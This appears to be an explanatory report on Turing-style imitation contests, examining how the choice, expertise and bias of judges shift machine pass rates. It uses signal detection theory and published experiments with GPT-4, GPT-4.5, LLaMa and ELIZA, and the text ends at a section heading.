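# How the choice, expertise and instruction of judges change the result of imitation contests

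## Imitation contests and the part judges play in them

An imitation contest is an experiment in which people exchange typed messages with hidden partners, some human and some computer programs, and then say which is which. The best-known form is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. Researchers have run imitation contests since 1972, first with small scripted programs and now with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The judge (Turing's word was "interrogator") is the person who questions the hidden partners and gives the verdict. The human witness is the hidden person the program competes against.

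The result of an imitation contest is usually the share of verdicts in which judges took the program for a person. That share depends on how well the program talks, but also on who the judges are, what they know about computers and about the people the program imitates, how much they have used chatbots, and what the organisers told them.

### Turing's interrogator and Turing's jury

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a guessing game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator of either sex, who sends them written questions and must decide which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer. If asked about his hair, he might write that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Turing then put a machine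 in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he called too meaningless to deserve discussion. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's role, and most experimenters since have set a machine against a person of either sex.

In the paper's most quoted remark about judges, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two parties correctly after five minutes of questioning. Elsewhere he mentioned that one could use "a number of interrogators" and compile statistics on how often they were right, but he did not say how many to use.

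*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) sets out two readings of "average" in Turing's description of the interrogator. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, takes the word to exclude computer scientists, psychologists and others whose training would give them an edge. Kabbach prefers a statistical reading, arguing that Turing wrote of a single average interrogator and so meant the mean of many people's verdicts. Kabbach grants that both can be true at once, but an experimenter following Copeland's reading would focus on screening out specialists, while one following Kabbach's would focus on collecting enough verdicts. An average also depends on the population it is taken over, which Turing did not specify.

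Turing was more definite about the judges in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion broadcast that January with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Here a jury replaces the lone interrogator. To pass, the machine must fool "a considerable proportion" of a jury "who should not be expert about machines", according to the published script quoted by Kabbach. Each jury judges quite a number of times and is sometimes dealing with a man, because otherwise, Turing explained, its members could say "It must be a machine" every time without proper consideration.

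In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot uses the BBC scripts to describe more of the rules. Judges may ask anything, and may also type things that aren't questions. The machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human. Turing also said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, twice the time in his 1950 forecast. But that forecast was about misleading an average interrogator three times in ten after five minutes, which is a different feat from surviving unrestricted questioning.

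Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Turing kept experts off the jury partly because of a view he set out in a 1948 report. Turing wrote there that how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself, and that a person who has found out the rules of a machine's behaviour may see no intelligence where another person does. On this account, Turing expected experts to deny the machine's intelligence because they could explain its behaviour. Gonçalves adds that Turing also wanted ordinary people's verdicts because they would show a shift in public opinion about machines, which experts might be too close to the subject to notice.

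The 1948 passage, however, is about crediting a machine with intelligence, while a judge in the test has the narrower job of identifying the machine. Knowing how programs behave could help with that job, whatever effect it has on the judge's opinion of them. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) accepts that choosing a non-specialist as judge made the test somewhat easier for the machine, and writers on the test still disagree about whether that was the right choice.

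### Two-party and three-party tests

In the three-party game of 1950, the judge talks with one human and one machine in the same session and must say which is the human. In one game from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a judge had up to five minutes to chat with a person and a program in side-by-side windows. The judge chose Witness A as the human, with 87% confidence, explaining that A had "human vibes" while B had "human imitation vibes". Witness A was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model that the experimenters had instructed to adopt a persona, and Witness B was the person. The game counted as a win for the machine. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, and blind guessing produces a win rate of 50%.

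The jury of 1952 faces a two-party test, in which the judge meets one hidden party at a time and says whether it is human or machine. Turing's 1950 paper describes something similar, an oral examination, which is in effect the game without player B. Examiners use it to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. In a two-party test, the judge would have to decide whether a person or a machine had written these answers, without a second set to compare them with. The pass rate is the share of conversations in which judges call the machine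 human.

Jones and Bergen give two reasons to think the three-party test is harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, while a two-party judge can only compare it with an idea of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human, while a two-party judge may call everyone human, or everyone a machine, for a whole session. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) adds that people readily see human traits in nonhuman things. In a two-party test this habit can only help the machine, but in a three-party test it also helps the human witness.

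Organisers have used both formats, sometimes in the same contest. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that began in 1991 and last took place in 2019, started with two-party conversations and switched to three-party ones in 2004. In its early years, judges ranked the hidden parties by how human each seemed and did not have to say which were human.

### Three pass marks

Turing's forecast that judges would be right at most 70% of the time became the first pass mark, and many people have taken it to mean that a machine must fool at least 30% of judges. In 2014 the University of Reading held a contest in which a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed. According to Temtsin and colleagues, Copeland objected that the organisers had mistaken a prediction for a scoring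 rule.

Copeland takes the scoring rule from the start of the 1950 paper, where Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with a man imitating a woman. Temtsin and colleagues followed this rule and ran 37 games of each sort. All but one of the judges in the machine games correctly identified OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. In a closer contest, the rule would oddly make the pass mark depend on how well the judges can tell men from women. A machine that caused the wrong answer in 35% of its games would pass if men imitating women did so in 30% of theirs, but fail if they did so in 45%.

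The most common pass mark today is 50%, or more exactly a rate not reliably different from 50%. The philosopher James Moor asked in 1976 whether the judge's chance of being right is significantly greater than 50%. Kabbach treats the 50% mark as true indistinguishability, and Turing's 70% as an easier target for a task that already looked hard enough at the time. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%.

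Users of this mark acknowledge that judges who pay no attention would also produce 50%, so a pass may reflect only bad judging. Jones and Bergen therefore entered ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. Judges chose ELIZA over the real person in only 23% of games, which showed that they could detect a large difference. The result also depends on sample size. One version of GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games (42%) against one group of judges, too few games for the rate to be significantly below 50%. The same rate over ten times as many games would have been a clear failure.

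By a third mark, the machine passes if judges call it human as often as they call the human witnesses human. In a three-party test this is equivalent to the 50% mark, because a human witness loses every game the machine wins. In a two-party test the marks differ, because judges often mistake real people for machines. In a two-party experiment that Jones and Bergen ran in May 2024, summarised by Temtsin and colleagues, judges called ELIZA human in 22% of conversations, the language model GPT-3.5 in 50%, its successor GPT-4 in 54% and the human witnesses in 67%.

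GPT-4's 54% is well above the 30% mark and also above the 50% mark, on which Jones and Bergen based their report of a pass. It is still 13 points below the score of the people it was imitating. Eugene Goostman's 33% is above the 30% mark but far below 50%. The same set of verdicts can therefore count as a pass under one mark and a failure under another, so readers need to know which mark the experimenters chose to learn much from the claim that a machine "passed the Turing test".

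### What Turing left open about judges

In a 1995 passage that Kabbach quotes, the computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained that the rules of the game "say nothing about the judge", although success depends heavily on how clever, knowledgeable and insightful the judge is. The complaint is mostly fair, though Turing did say "average" and "not expert".

Turing did not say where the judges should come from, and experimenters have mostly used whoever was available. The judge pool is the population that experimenters draw on and how they recruit from it. Jones and Bergen used two pools, psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and workers on Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Turing did not mention payment or any other incentive for judges to try hard. In the broadcast, he also did not specify how large a jury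 should be or how much of it makes "a considerable proportion".

The requirement that judges be "not expert about machines" could exclude only engineers, or anyone who has read about the test. Temtsin and colleagues interpreted it broadly and excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments from their machine game. In the man–woman game, they excluded psychology experts instead, and more than half of the participants studied computer and data science. Their benchmark, the man–woman game, therefore used a rather different set of people from their test, the machine game, but this is hard to fault when the instructions give so little detail.

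Turing said just as little about what to tell the judges. In the 1950 game, they know that they face one human and one machine. The 1952 jury sometimes meets a man instead of a machine, but Turing did not say how often, or whether the jury should know the frequency. In neither text did he specify whether an organiser should warn judges about the tricks a machine may use, or tell them what kind of program it is.

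Three kinds of judge recur in the experiments. A naive judge has no special knowledge of computers or chatbots, and is roughly the person Turing asked for. A machine expert knows how conversational programs work and where they tend to fail. An insider judge belongs to the group the machine is imitating, or knows that group professionally. In 1972, for example, physicians read transcripts of interviews with PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. These physicians were insiders, and they found it difficult to tell the program from a human. Turing's first game also allows for insiders, since the interrogator may be a woman, who can test the answers against her own experience.

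Being an insider doesn't depend on knowing about machines, so a judge can be both naive and an insider. Most of Temtsin and colleagues' judges at the University of Canterbury were probably both, because the experimenters excluded computer scientists and told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a Canterbury student.

Suppose a naive jury and a jury of machine experts question the same program under the same rules, and the first calls it human 60% of the time and the second 20%. On two of the three pass marks, the program has passed with one jury and failed with the other. This raises the question of whether a pass rate is a property of the machine alone or of the machine and its judges together. If it is a property of the machine alone, at least one jury has measured it badly, and better sampling or a better choice of judges should bring the figures closer together. If it is a property of the machine and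 its judges together, both figures are right, but neither means much without a description of the judges.

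## How judges' answers become a pass rate

Two juries can give the same machine different pass rates because one is better at telling machines from people. Even if they are equally good at this, one may be more willing to call a partner human when in doubt. The pass rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures judges' skill and their willingness to answer "human" separately.

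*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from medicine. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray. Researchers later found that this was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others before they reported a problem.

### Sensitivity and bias

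Suppose a judge ends each conversation with an impression of how human the hidden partner seemed, and picture that impression as a point on a line, with more human to the right. Conversations with real people land at different points, since some people chat freely and others give one-word answers. Conversations with the machine vary too. Under the theory's assumptions, each set of points forms a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide. The machine's curve lies well to the left of the human one if the machine is a poor imitator, and nearly coincides with it if the machine is a very good one.

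Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width). When d′ is 0, the judge can't tell machines from people. When it is 2, a judge who doesn't favor either answer is right about 84% of the time.

The judge also needs a threshold, and calls a partner human if the impression is above it. A trusting judge sets it low and a suspicious judge sets it high. Moving the threshold changes how often the judge says "human" but doesn't move the curves.

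Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but an experimenter can work out both quantities from two proportions. H is the share of human witnesses that judges call human, and F is the share of machine conversations in which they say "human", which is the pass rate. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The function Φ does the reverse. The criterion, c, is the threshold's signed distance from the midpoint between the two peaks. It is 0 if the judge favours neither answer, negative if the judge favours "human" and positive if the judge favours "machine". Some researchers treat the machine as the thing to detect, which reverses the sign of c and leaves d′ unchanged.

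Rearranging the formulas gives a pass rate of Φ(−d′/2 − c). The table compares three judges who question the same machine with the same sensitivity, d′ = 0.8, and differ only in where they set the threshold. The last column assumes that half of the hidden partners are machines.

| Judge | c | Says "human" to a person | Says "human" to the machine (pass rate) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
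| Even-handed | 0 | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Trusting | −0.5 | 82% | 54% | 64% |
| Suspicious | +0.5 | 46% | 18% | 64% |

The pass rate is three times as high with the trusting judge as with the suspicious one, though both give the same share of correct verdicts. This machine would clear both the 30% and the 50% pass marks with a jury of trusting judges, and neither with a jury of suspicious ones. The pass mark that compares the machine with the human witnesses depends less on the judge. The machine falls short of the humans with all three judges, because H is larger than F whenever d′ is above 0. Judges therefore call the machine human as often as they call people human exactly when d′ is 0.

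In a three-party test, the judge forms an impression of each partner and picks the one who seems more human. The person seems more human by d′ on average, but both impressions vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 instead of 1. The machine's win rate is therefore Φ(−d′/√2), or about 29% when d′ = 0.8.

All three judges in the table would produce the same 29% in the three-party test, because a judge's general trust or suspicion applies equally to both partners and cancels out. Switching from the two-party to the three-party test would lower the machine's score with the trusting judge from 54% to 29%, but raise it with the suspicious judge from 18% to 29%. The three-party test is therefore harder for a machine only if the two-party judges would have been trusting or roughly even-handed.

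These calculations depend on assumptions that imitation contests rarely check. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is free of bias only if the curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and that yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether they are. Equal widths are doubtful here, since the human witnesses are many people while the machine is often one program with one set of instructions. The √2 rule is doubtful too. Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed 17 earlier experiments in which people chose between two intervals, and ran one of their own. They found little evidence that such choices are free of bias, and their own data did not fit the rule. Judges might, for example, tend to favour the first or left-hand option, which pulls the win rate towards 50% if organisers place the machine at random.

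Still, experimenters can test the theory's predictions. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models as judges of written texts, told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. If the theory describes the models' verdicts, this information should change c but not d′.

### Two published pass rates

The largest two-party test so far was an online game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in its first month and made over 10 million guesses. Each player chatted anonymously for two minutes with another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters, so most chats had four or five messages from each side.

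The company behind the game, AI21 Labs, ran the bots on several language models, including GPT-4, and gave each bot a character. One was a witty 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who made spelling mistakes and refused to answer factual questions. The bots paused as if typing, and some left the chat when a player was offensive.

Players correctly identified humans 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time, so the bots' pass rate was 40%. Overall, players were right 68% of the time, which is closer to 73% because more of the guesses were about humans. Since z(0.73) is 0.61 and z(0.40) is −0.25, d′ is about 0.87, meaning players could tell bots from people moderately well, and c is about −0.18, meaning they leaned slightly towards answering "human". Unbiased players with the same sensitivity would have passed the bots 33% of the time.

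Chance level for identifying bots is 50% only if players call half of all their partners human. A player who says "human" every time scores 0% on bots and 100% on people, but tells the two apart no better or worse than someone who tosses a coin. Jannai and colleagues' description of the 60% score on bots as not much higher than chance therefore depends on how often players answered "human" overall.

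A bot's pass rate can mislead because it depends on how readily judges say "human" as well as on how well they tell humans from bots. Players who were excessively polite in the chat identified 52.2% of bots and 80.9% of humans, while players who used rude language identified 63.6% of bots and 76.2% of humans. The bots' pass rate was therefore 48% with the polite players and 36% with the rude ones. The difference in the two groups' ability to tell humans from bots was fairly small, with a d′ of 0.93 for the polite players and 1.06 for the rude ones. Most of the gap in the pass rate came from the polite players' greater readiness to say "human" (a criterion of −0.41, against −0.18 for the rude players). Politeness may also have changed how their partners replied, so the comparison isn't purely between two kinds of judge.

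In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) criticise the game on three counts. The short turns ruled out complex questions. Every player was both judge and witness, and so spent part of the two minutes proving their own humanity. And the game had no weak program for comparison, so carelessness by some players cannot be ruled out. Many players also pretended to be bots for fun, sometimes opening a message with "As an AI language model". This moves the human curve towards the machine's and lowers d′, although neither the machine nor the judge has changed.

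Jones and Bergen's own online test, reported in the same 2023 paper, gave judges and witnesses separate roles and used ELIZA as the weak program. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) kept both features. The experimenters recruited 500 people on Prolific, assigned about 100 of them to be human witnesses, and told them to convince the judge that they were human. After exclusions, the remaining 402 participants each judged one conversation of up to five minutes. About a quarter of these judges talked to a person, and the rest talked to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. The experimenters told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play a young, casual, slightly sassy person who spells badly and doesn't know very much.

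Judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and people human 67% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.34 and a criterion of about −0.27. They were slightly able to tell GPT-4 from a person and were biased toward answering "human". With only about 100 conversations of each kind, the true d′ could be anywhere from close to 0 to about 0.7. In Jones and Bergen's own tests, GPT-4's pass rate was not reliably different from 50%, but the human rate was reliably higher than GPT-4's. The paper's title reflects only the comparison with 50%. Judges with the same sensitivity but no bias would have passed GPT-4 about 43% of the time, and in a three-party test GPT-4 would have won about 41% of the time.

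The trusting judge in the worked example also passed the machine 54% of the time, but was more than twice as sensitive as the judges in the experiment. That judge called real people human 82% of the time, compared with 67% in the experiment. Without the rate for real people, a reader can't tell whether a 54% pass rate comes from a convincing machine or from trusting judges.

ELIZA's pass rate in the same experiment was 22%, which gives a d′ of 1.21. From this, the √2 rule predicts a win rate of about 20% in a three-party test, close to the 23% that Jones and Bergen measured in their later three-party experiment with different judges. The judges' criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, so it changes when a weaker program replaces a stronger one, even if the judges' threshold stays the same. In the earlier experiment it was +0.17 for ELIZA, which makes the judges look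 suspicious of ELIZA and trusting of GPT-4, but they can't have adjusted their thresholds to the program because nobody told them which one they would meet. Two juries' criteria are therefore comparable only if both faced the same machine.

Jones and Bergen also asked judges how confident they were. Those who called GPT-4 human were 73% confident on average, which suggests that they weren't guessing at random. More confident judges were more often right about ELIZA but more often wrong about human witnesses.

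### Win rates above 50%

If judges pick the machine as the human much more than half the time, over enough games to rule out luck, they must be detecting some difference between the two but mistaking which one is human. In the formula, a machine win rate above 50% corresponds to a negative d′.

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73%, for example, implies a d′ of about −0.87. The d′ in "Human or Not" is equally far from 0, but positive. Reversing every one of the judges' verdicts on GPT-4.5 would have correctly identified the real person 73% of the time.

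Stanislaw and Todorov say that negative values can come from sampling error or from people giving the opposite of the answer they intended. In an imitation contest, a mistaken idea of how machines write is a more likely source. A judge who believes that machines never make spelling mistakes will consistently choose wrongly if the machine is told to make typing errors and the person types carefully.

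A win rate of 73% means that judges usually picked the machine as the human, but it also shows that the machine's messages differ from those of the people it competed against. If the standard is being indistinguishable from a person, a machine that wins 50% of its games is the better imitation. A pass mark of "not significantly below 50%" accepts both results without distinguishing between them.

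### A pool's rate is an average

So far the calculations have treated a jury as if it were one judge. In practice a pool's pass rate is a weighted average of the rates its individual judges would produce:

pass rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here p₁ is the rate at which the first judge passes the machine, and w₁ is that judge's share of the conversations. If the trusting and suspicious judges from the worked example each hold half the conversations, the machine passes 36% of the time. It passes 47% of the time with four trusting judges for every suspicious one, and 26% with four suspicious judges for every trusting one. All the judges have the same sensitivity and the machine never changes, so the difference comes entirely from which judges are recruited.

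A judge's weight in the pass rate also depends on how many games they play. Jones and Bergen's judges in 2024 each gave one verdict, so they counted equally. "Human or Not" didn't limit the number of games, so people who played often had more influence on its 40% figure than people who played once.

An average can also hide disagreement about the machine. Suppose half the judges in a three-party test have a d′ of 1 and the other half have a d′ of −1. The machine wins 24% of its games with the first half and 76% with the second. Its overall win rate is 50%, which people usually read as proof that nobody can tell the difference, even though every judge in the pool can.

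Calculating d′ from answers pooled across judges has a similar weakness. Morey et al. (2008) show that pooling distorts the estimate, however much data there is. In the pool of half trusting and half suspicious judges, the judges call people human 64% of the time and the machine human 36% of the time. This gives a d′ of 0.71, although every judge in the pool has a d′ of 0.8. The values for "Human or Not" and for Jones and Bergen's experiment also come from pooled figures and may be somewhat too low for the same reason.

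A near-chance average can hide some better judges. Researchers can check for this by collecting many verdicts from each judge and calculating d′ for each one. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of teams made up of people and AI systems, used this check. It isn't possible when each judge gives only one verdict.

### Clues in the text and clues the judge uses

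Even a correctly measured d′ near 0 can have two explanations. The machine's messages may contain almost nothing that distinguishes them from a person's, in which case no judge could do better, or the judges may miss clues that are there. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) call the information in the text "encoding" and the judge's use of it "readout", and they designed an experiment to measure each.

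The researchers started from the Strange Stories test, in which people read short scenes involving lies, irony or misunderstandings and explain why a character behaved as they did. They paired people's answers with GPT-4's answers to the same story, and later did the same with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. They kept only correct answers, so that a judge couldn't identify the machine by its mistakes. This left 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

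The judges were 3,824 native English speakers from Prolific, each of whom saw one pair. Half had to pick the answer the AI had written, and the other half the answer the human had written. GPT-4 judged the GPT-4 pairs under the same two instructions, and GPT-5 judged the GPT-5 pairs.

Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to measure the information in the text. It scored each pair on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition, and combined the scores into a prediction. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-4's answers were identifiable mainly because they were longer and more repetitive and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's, and the most useful clues were their denser punctuation and lack of typing errors.

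The judges' results are below. The last column converts d′ into the share of correct choices for a judge who doesn't favour either position.

| Judge | AI answers written by | Asked to find | d′ | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | the AI | 1.36 | 75% |
| People | GPT-4 | the human | 1.10 | 71% |
| People | GPT-5 | the AI | 0.77 | 65% |
| People | GPT-5 | the human | 0.27 | 55% |
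| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the AI | 0.79 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | the human | −1.11 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | the AI | 2.09 | 85% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | the human | 2.01 | 84% |

The conversion depends on which version of d′ a paper uses. For choices between two options, Georgeson's course notes, *Sensitivity and Bias*, give a formula that divides z(H) − z(F) by √2 to make the result comparable with d′ from judging one item at a time. Zhao and colleagues do not divide by √2, so the share correct for their figures is Φ(d′/2). Using Φ(d′/√2) by mistake would turn the 65% for people looking for GPT-5 into 71%. On the scale of the worked example, people's sensitivity to GPT-5 was about 0.54 when they looked for the AI and 0.19 when they looked for the human.

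GPT-5's scores as a judge are too low in the table. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each pair of answers, from four verdicts in each order, and applied a standard correction that prevents infinite values when every verdict is right. Hautus, in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, found in simulations that this correction always underestimates d′. With so few verdicts per pair, even a perfect judge would score only 2.56. GPT-5 was probably right about nine times in ten, close to the classifier's accuracy.

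People did much worse than the classifier on the same GPT-5 answers, so most of their errors came from missing or misusing clues that were present. Zhao and colleagues modelled which features predicted people's choices and found that people still relied heavily on length, which had been the best clue to GPT-4 but was of little use for spotting GPT-5. People made only weak use of punctuation and typing errors. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since the classifier learned from labelled examples while each person saw a single pair with no practice. However, GPT-5 had no training on these pairs either and did about as well as the classifier when it acted as a judge, though it may have helped that the answers came from the same model.

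People did better when asked to find the AI's answer than when asked to find the human's, slightly so with GPT-4's answers and clearly so with GPT-5's. The two questions should produce the same d′, because with only two answers, picking out one also identifies the other. Organisers of three-party tests usually ask for the human. If these choices had been games in such a test, GPT-5's win rate would have been about 45% with that question and about 35% if judges had been asked for the AI. In a contest of 100 games, 45% is not significantly below chance and would count as a pass, while 35% would be a failure.

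GPT-4's behaviour as a judge shows how a negative d′ can arise. It tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. This was usually correct when it had to find the AI, but made it wrong about 70% of the time when it had to find the human. It also strongly tended to choose the first answer, which reduces its accuracy in the AI task from 65% to about 62%.

Newer models are not automatically good judges either. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken conversations, nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. Several models called most conversations human, while at least one strongly favored calling them machine.

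Zhao and colleagues also asked the human judges how often they used chatbots, and compared those who used them at least a few times a week with the rest. Chatbot use made no difference to sensitivity with GPT-4's answers. With GPT-5's answers, frequent users were better at finding the AI but no better at finding the human. When looking for the AI, they had stopped treating length as a clue and gave weight to punctuation and typing errors instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that exposure to chatbots helps people update their idea of how machines write. The result fits that explanation, but people who choose to use chatbots often may also differ from other people in other ways.

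After choosing, each judge wrote an explanation, which the researchers compared with the features that predicted the judge's choices. People's explanations matched their choices better than GPT-5's did. For example, GPT-5 described greater detail as a sign of AI, but it was more likely to choose "human" when there was more detail. A judge's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether its stated reasons are true.

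All of this concerns judges who read finished answers and asked no questions. The 92.5% measures how much those particular answers revealed about their source. Nobody had told GPT-5 to pass as human, and a persona with deliberate spelling mistakes would have removed one of the best remaining clues. In a live test, a judge can produce new clues by asking something that people and machines answer differently, so a low d′ may also mean that the judge never asked a revealing question.

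## The same machine before different groups of judges

An experimenter can measure how much a machine's score depends on its judges by running the same contest twice, with judges from different pools. Jones and Bergen did this in a three-party experiment they released in March 2025. They published the full account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026, and added a longer contest with new judges.

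### One contest, two pools

The student pool was 126 San Diego undergraduates, who took part for course credit and averaged 21 years old. The other pool was 158 paid workers from Prolific, who averaged 39. The researchers ran the contest with the students first, then repeated it with the workers to see whether the results would hold.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness, in random order. The judge opened both conversations and had up to five minutes, with a limit of 300 characters per message. Judges could stop early if they had made up their minds. The typical game had eight messages. Nobody told the judges whether their verdicts were right, so they could not learn from their mistakes between rounds.

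GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B each appeared in two versions. In the basic version, a short prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, appeared only in the basic version, and ELIZA again served to check whether judges were paying attention. Over four games, each judge was due to meet GPT-4.5 with the persona, LLaMa with the persona, one of these two models without it, and either GPT-4o or ELIZA.

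After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The table gives the machines' wins in each pool. As before, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%.

| Machine | Wins against students | Wins against Prolific workers | Gap in points | Passes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69.2%) | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 6 | both pools |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 19 | both pools |
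| LLaMa-3.1, basic | 14 of 53 (26.4%) | 33 of 70 (47.1%) | 21 | workers only |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 18 of 65 (27.7%) | 32 of 76 (42.1%) | 14 | workers only |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 9 | neither pool |
| GPT-4o, basic | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | 9 | neither pool |

All six machines won more often when workers judged than when students did. Across all games, students picked the real person 61% of the time and workers 47%. UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes the students as slightly better, which understates the 14-point gap.

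Two of the six machines, the basic versions of LLaMa and GPT-4.5, pass with the Prolific workers but fail with the students. The same is true under Turing's 30% mark, as both score a little below 30% with students and well above it with workers. A researcher who ran only the Prolific contest would have reported that these models pass without a persona, but would have reported that they need one after running only the student contest.

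LLaMa with the persona passes in both pools, but the result is stronger among workers, who chose it over the real person significantly more than half the time. Students chose it slightly less than half the time, and 108 games are too few to tell whether the true rate is below 50%. Only GPT-4.5 with the persona has a win rate significantly above 50% in both pools.

The order of the machines hardly depends on the pool of judges. In both pools, GPT-4.5 with the persona comes first, LLaMa with the persona second, and ELIZA and GPT-4o last. The two basic versions in the middle swap places, but they are so close in both pools that the swap means little. These results are therefore fairly dependable for ranking the machines as imitators, but much less so for deciding whether a given machine passes.

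Replacing student judges with workers raised LLaMa's win rate about as much as adding the persona, which Jones and Bergen present as decisive. With student judges, LLaMa won 26% of the time without the persona and 45% with it. With workers as judges, it won 47% of the time without the persona.

### Testing the gap

Some of the difference between the pools could be luck, because each rate comes from a limited number of games. The usual check divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. The result is also called z, though it is a different thing from the function z in the formula for d′. For LLaMa with the persona, the calculation starts from the win rate in both pools together:

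p = (49 + 90) / (108 + 139) = 0.563

standard error = √[0.563 × 0.437 × (1/108 + 1/139)] = 0.064

z = (0.647 − 0.454) / 0.064 ≈ 3.0

If the two pools had the same win rate, a gap at least this large would occur in only about 2 of every 1,000 experiments. LLaMa has the highest z of the six machines, and picking the highest of six makes a fluke more likely, but the probability is still below 2% after multiplying it by six to correct for this. The true gap is probably between 7 and 32 points.

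The same test gives a z of 2.3 for basic LLaMa and 1.8 for basic GPT-4.5. For the other three machines, it gives about 1.2 or less, which chance could easily produce. This doesn't show that GPT-4.5 with the persona does equally well in every pool, because its 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Workers may have been considerably easier for it to fool than students were, or slightly harder.

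### Careless judges would leave a different pattern

The paid workers may have clicked through the games without much thought. This could explain why ELIZA did better against them, because guessing pulls win rates towards 50%. For guessing alone to raise ELIZA's rate from 18% to 27%, about 29% of the workers' verdicts would have to be pure guesses, on top of any guessing by the students.

The same amount of guessing would have lowered the win rate of GPT-4.5 with the persona from 69% to about 64%, but it won 75.5% of its games against workers. LLaMa with the persona would have risen from 45% to 47%, but it reached 65%. Guessing could not have raised its win rate above 50%, so the workers were misreading a real difference.

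Research on survey-takers also counts against the suspicion. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to participants including 496 people from Prolific and 555 undergraduates recruited through SONA, the system that San Diego also used. People from Prolific were more likely than the students to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had just read. However, Douglas and colleagues admitted only Prolific members with at least 100 completed surveys and an approval rating of 95% or more, and filling in a survey carefully is a different skill from questioning a hidden partner.

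The workers' age doesn't explain much either. Within the Prolific pool, where ages varied widely, older judges were not reliably worse than younger ones. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequency of chatbot use predicted accuracy in either pool. Students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, and workers asked more about emotions, but students were more accurate with every type of question except one. Students who thought they had done well usually had, but workers' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their results.

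### Students as judges and students as witnesses

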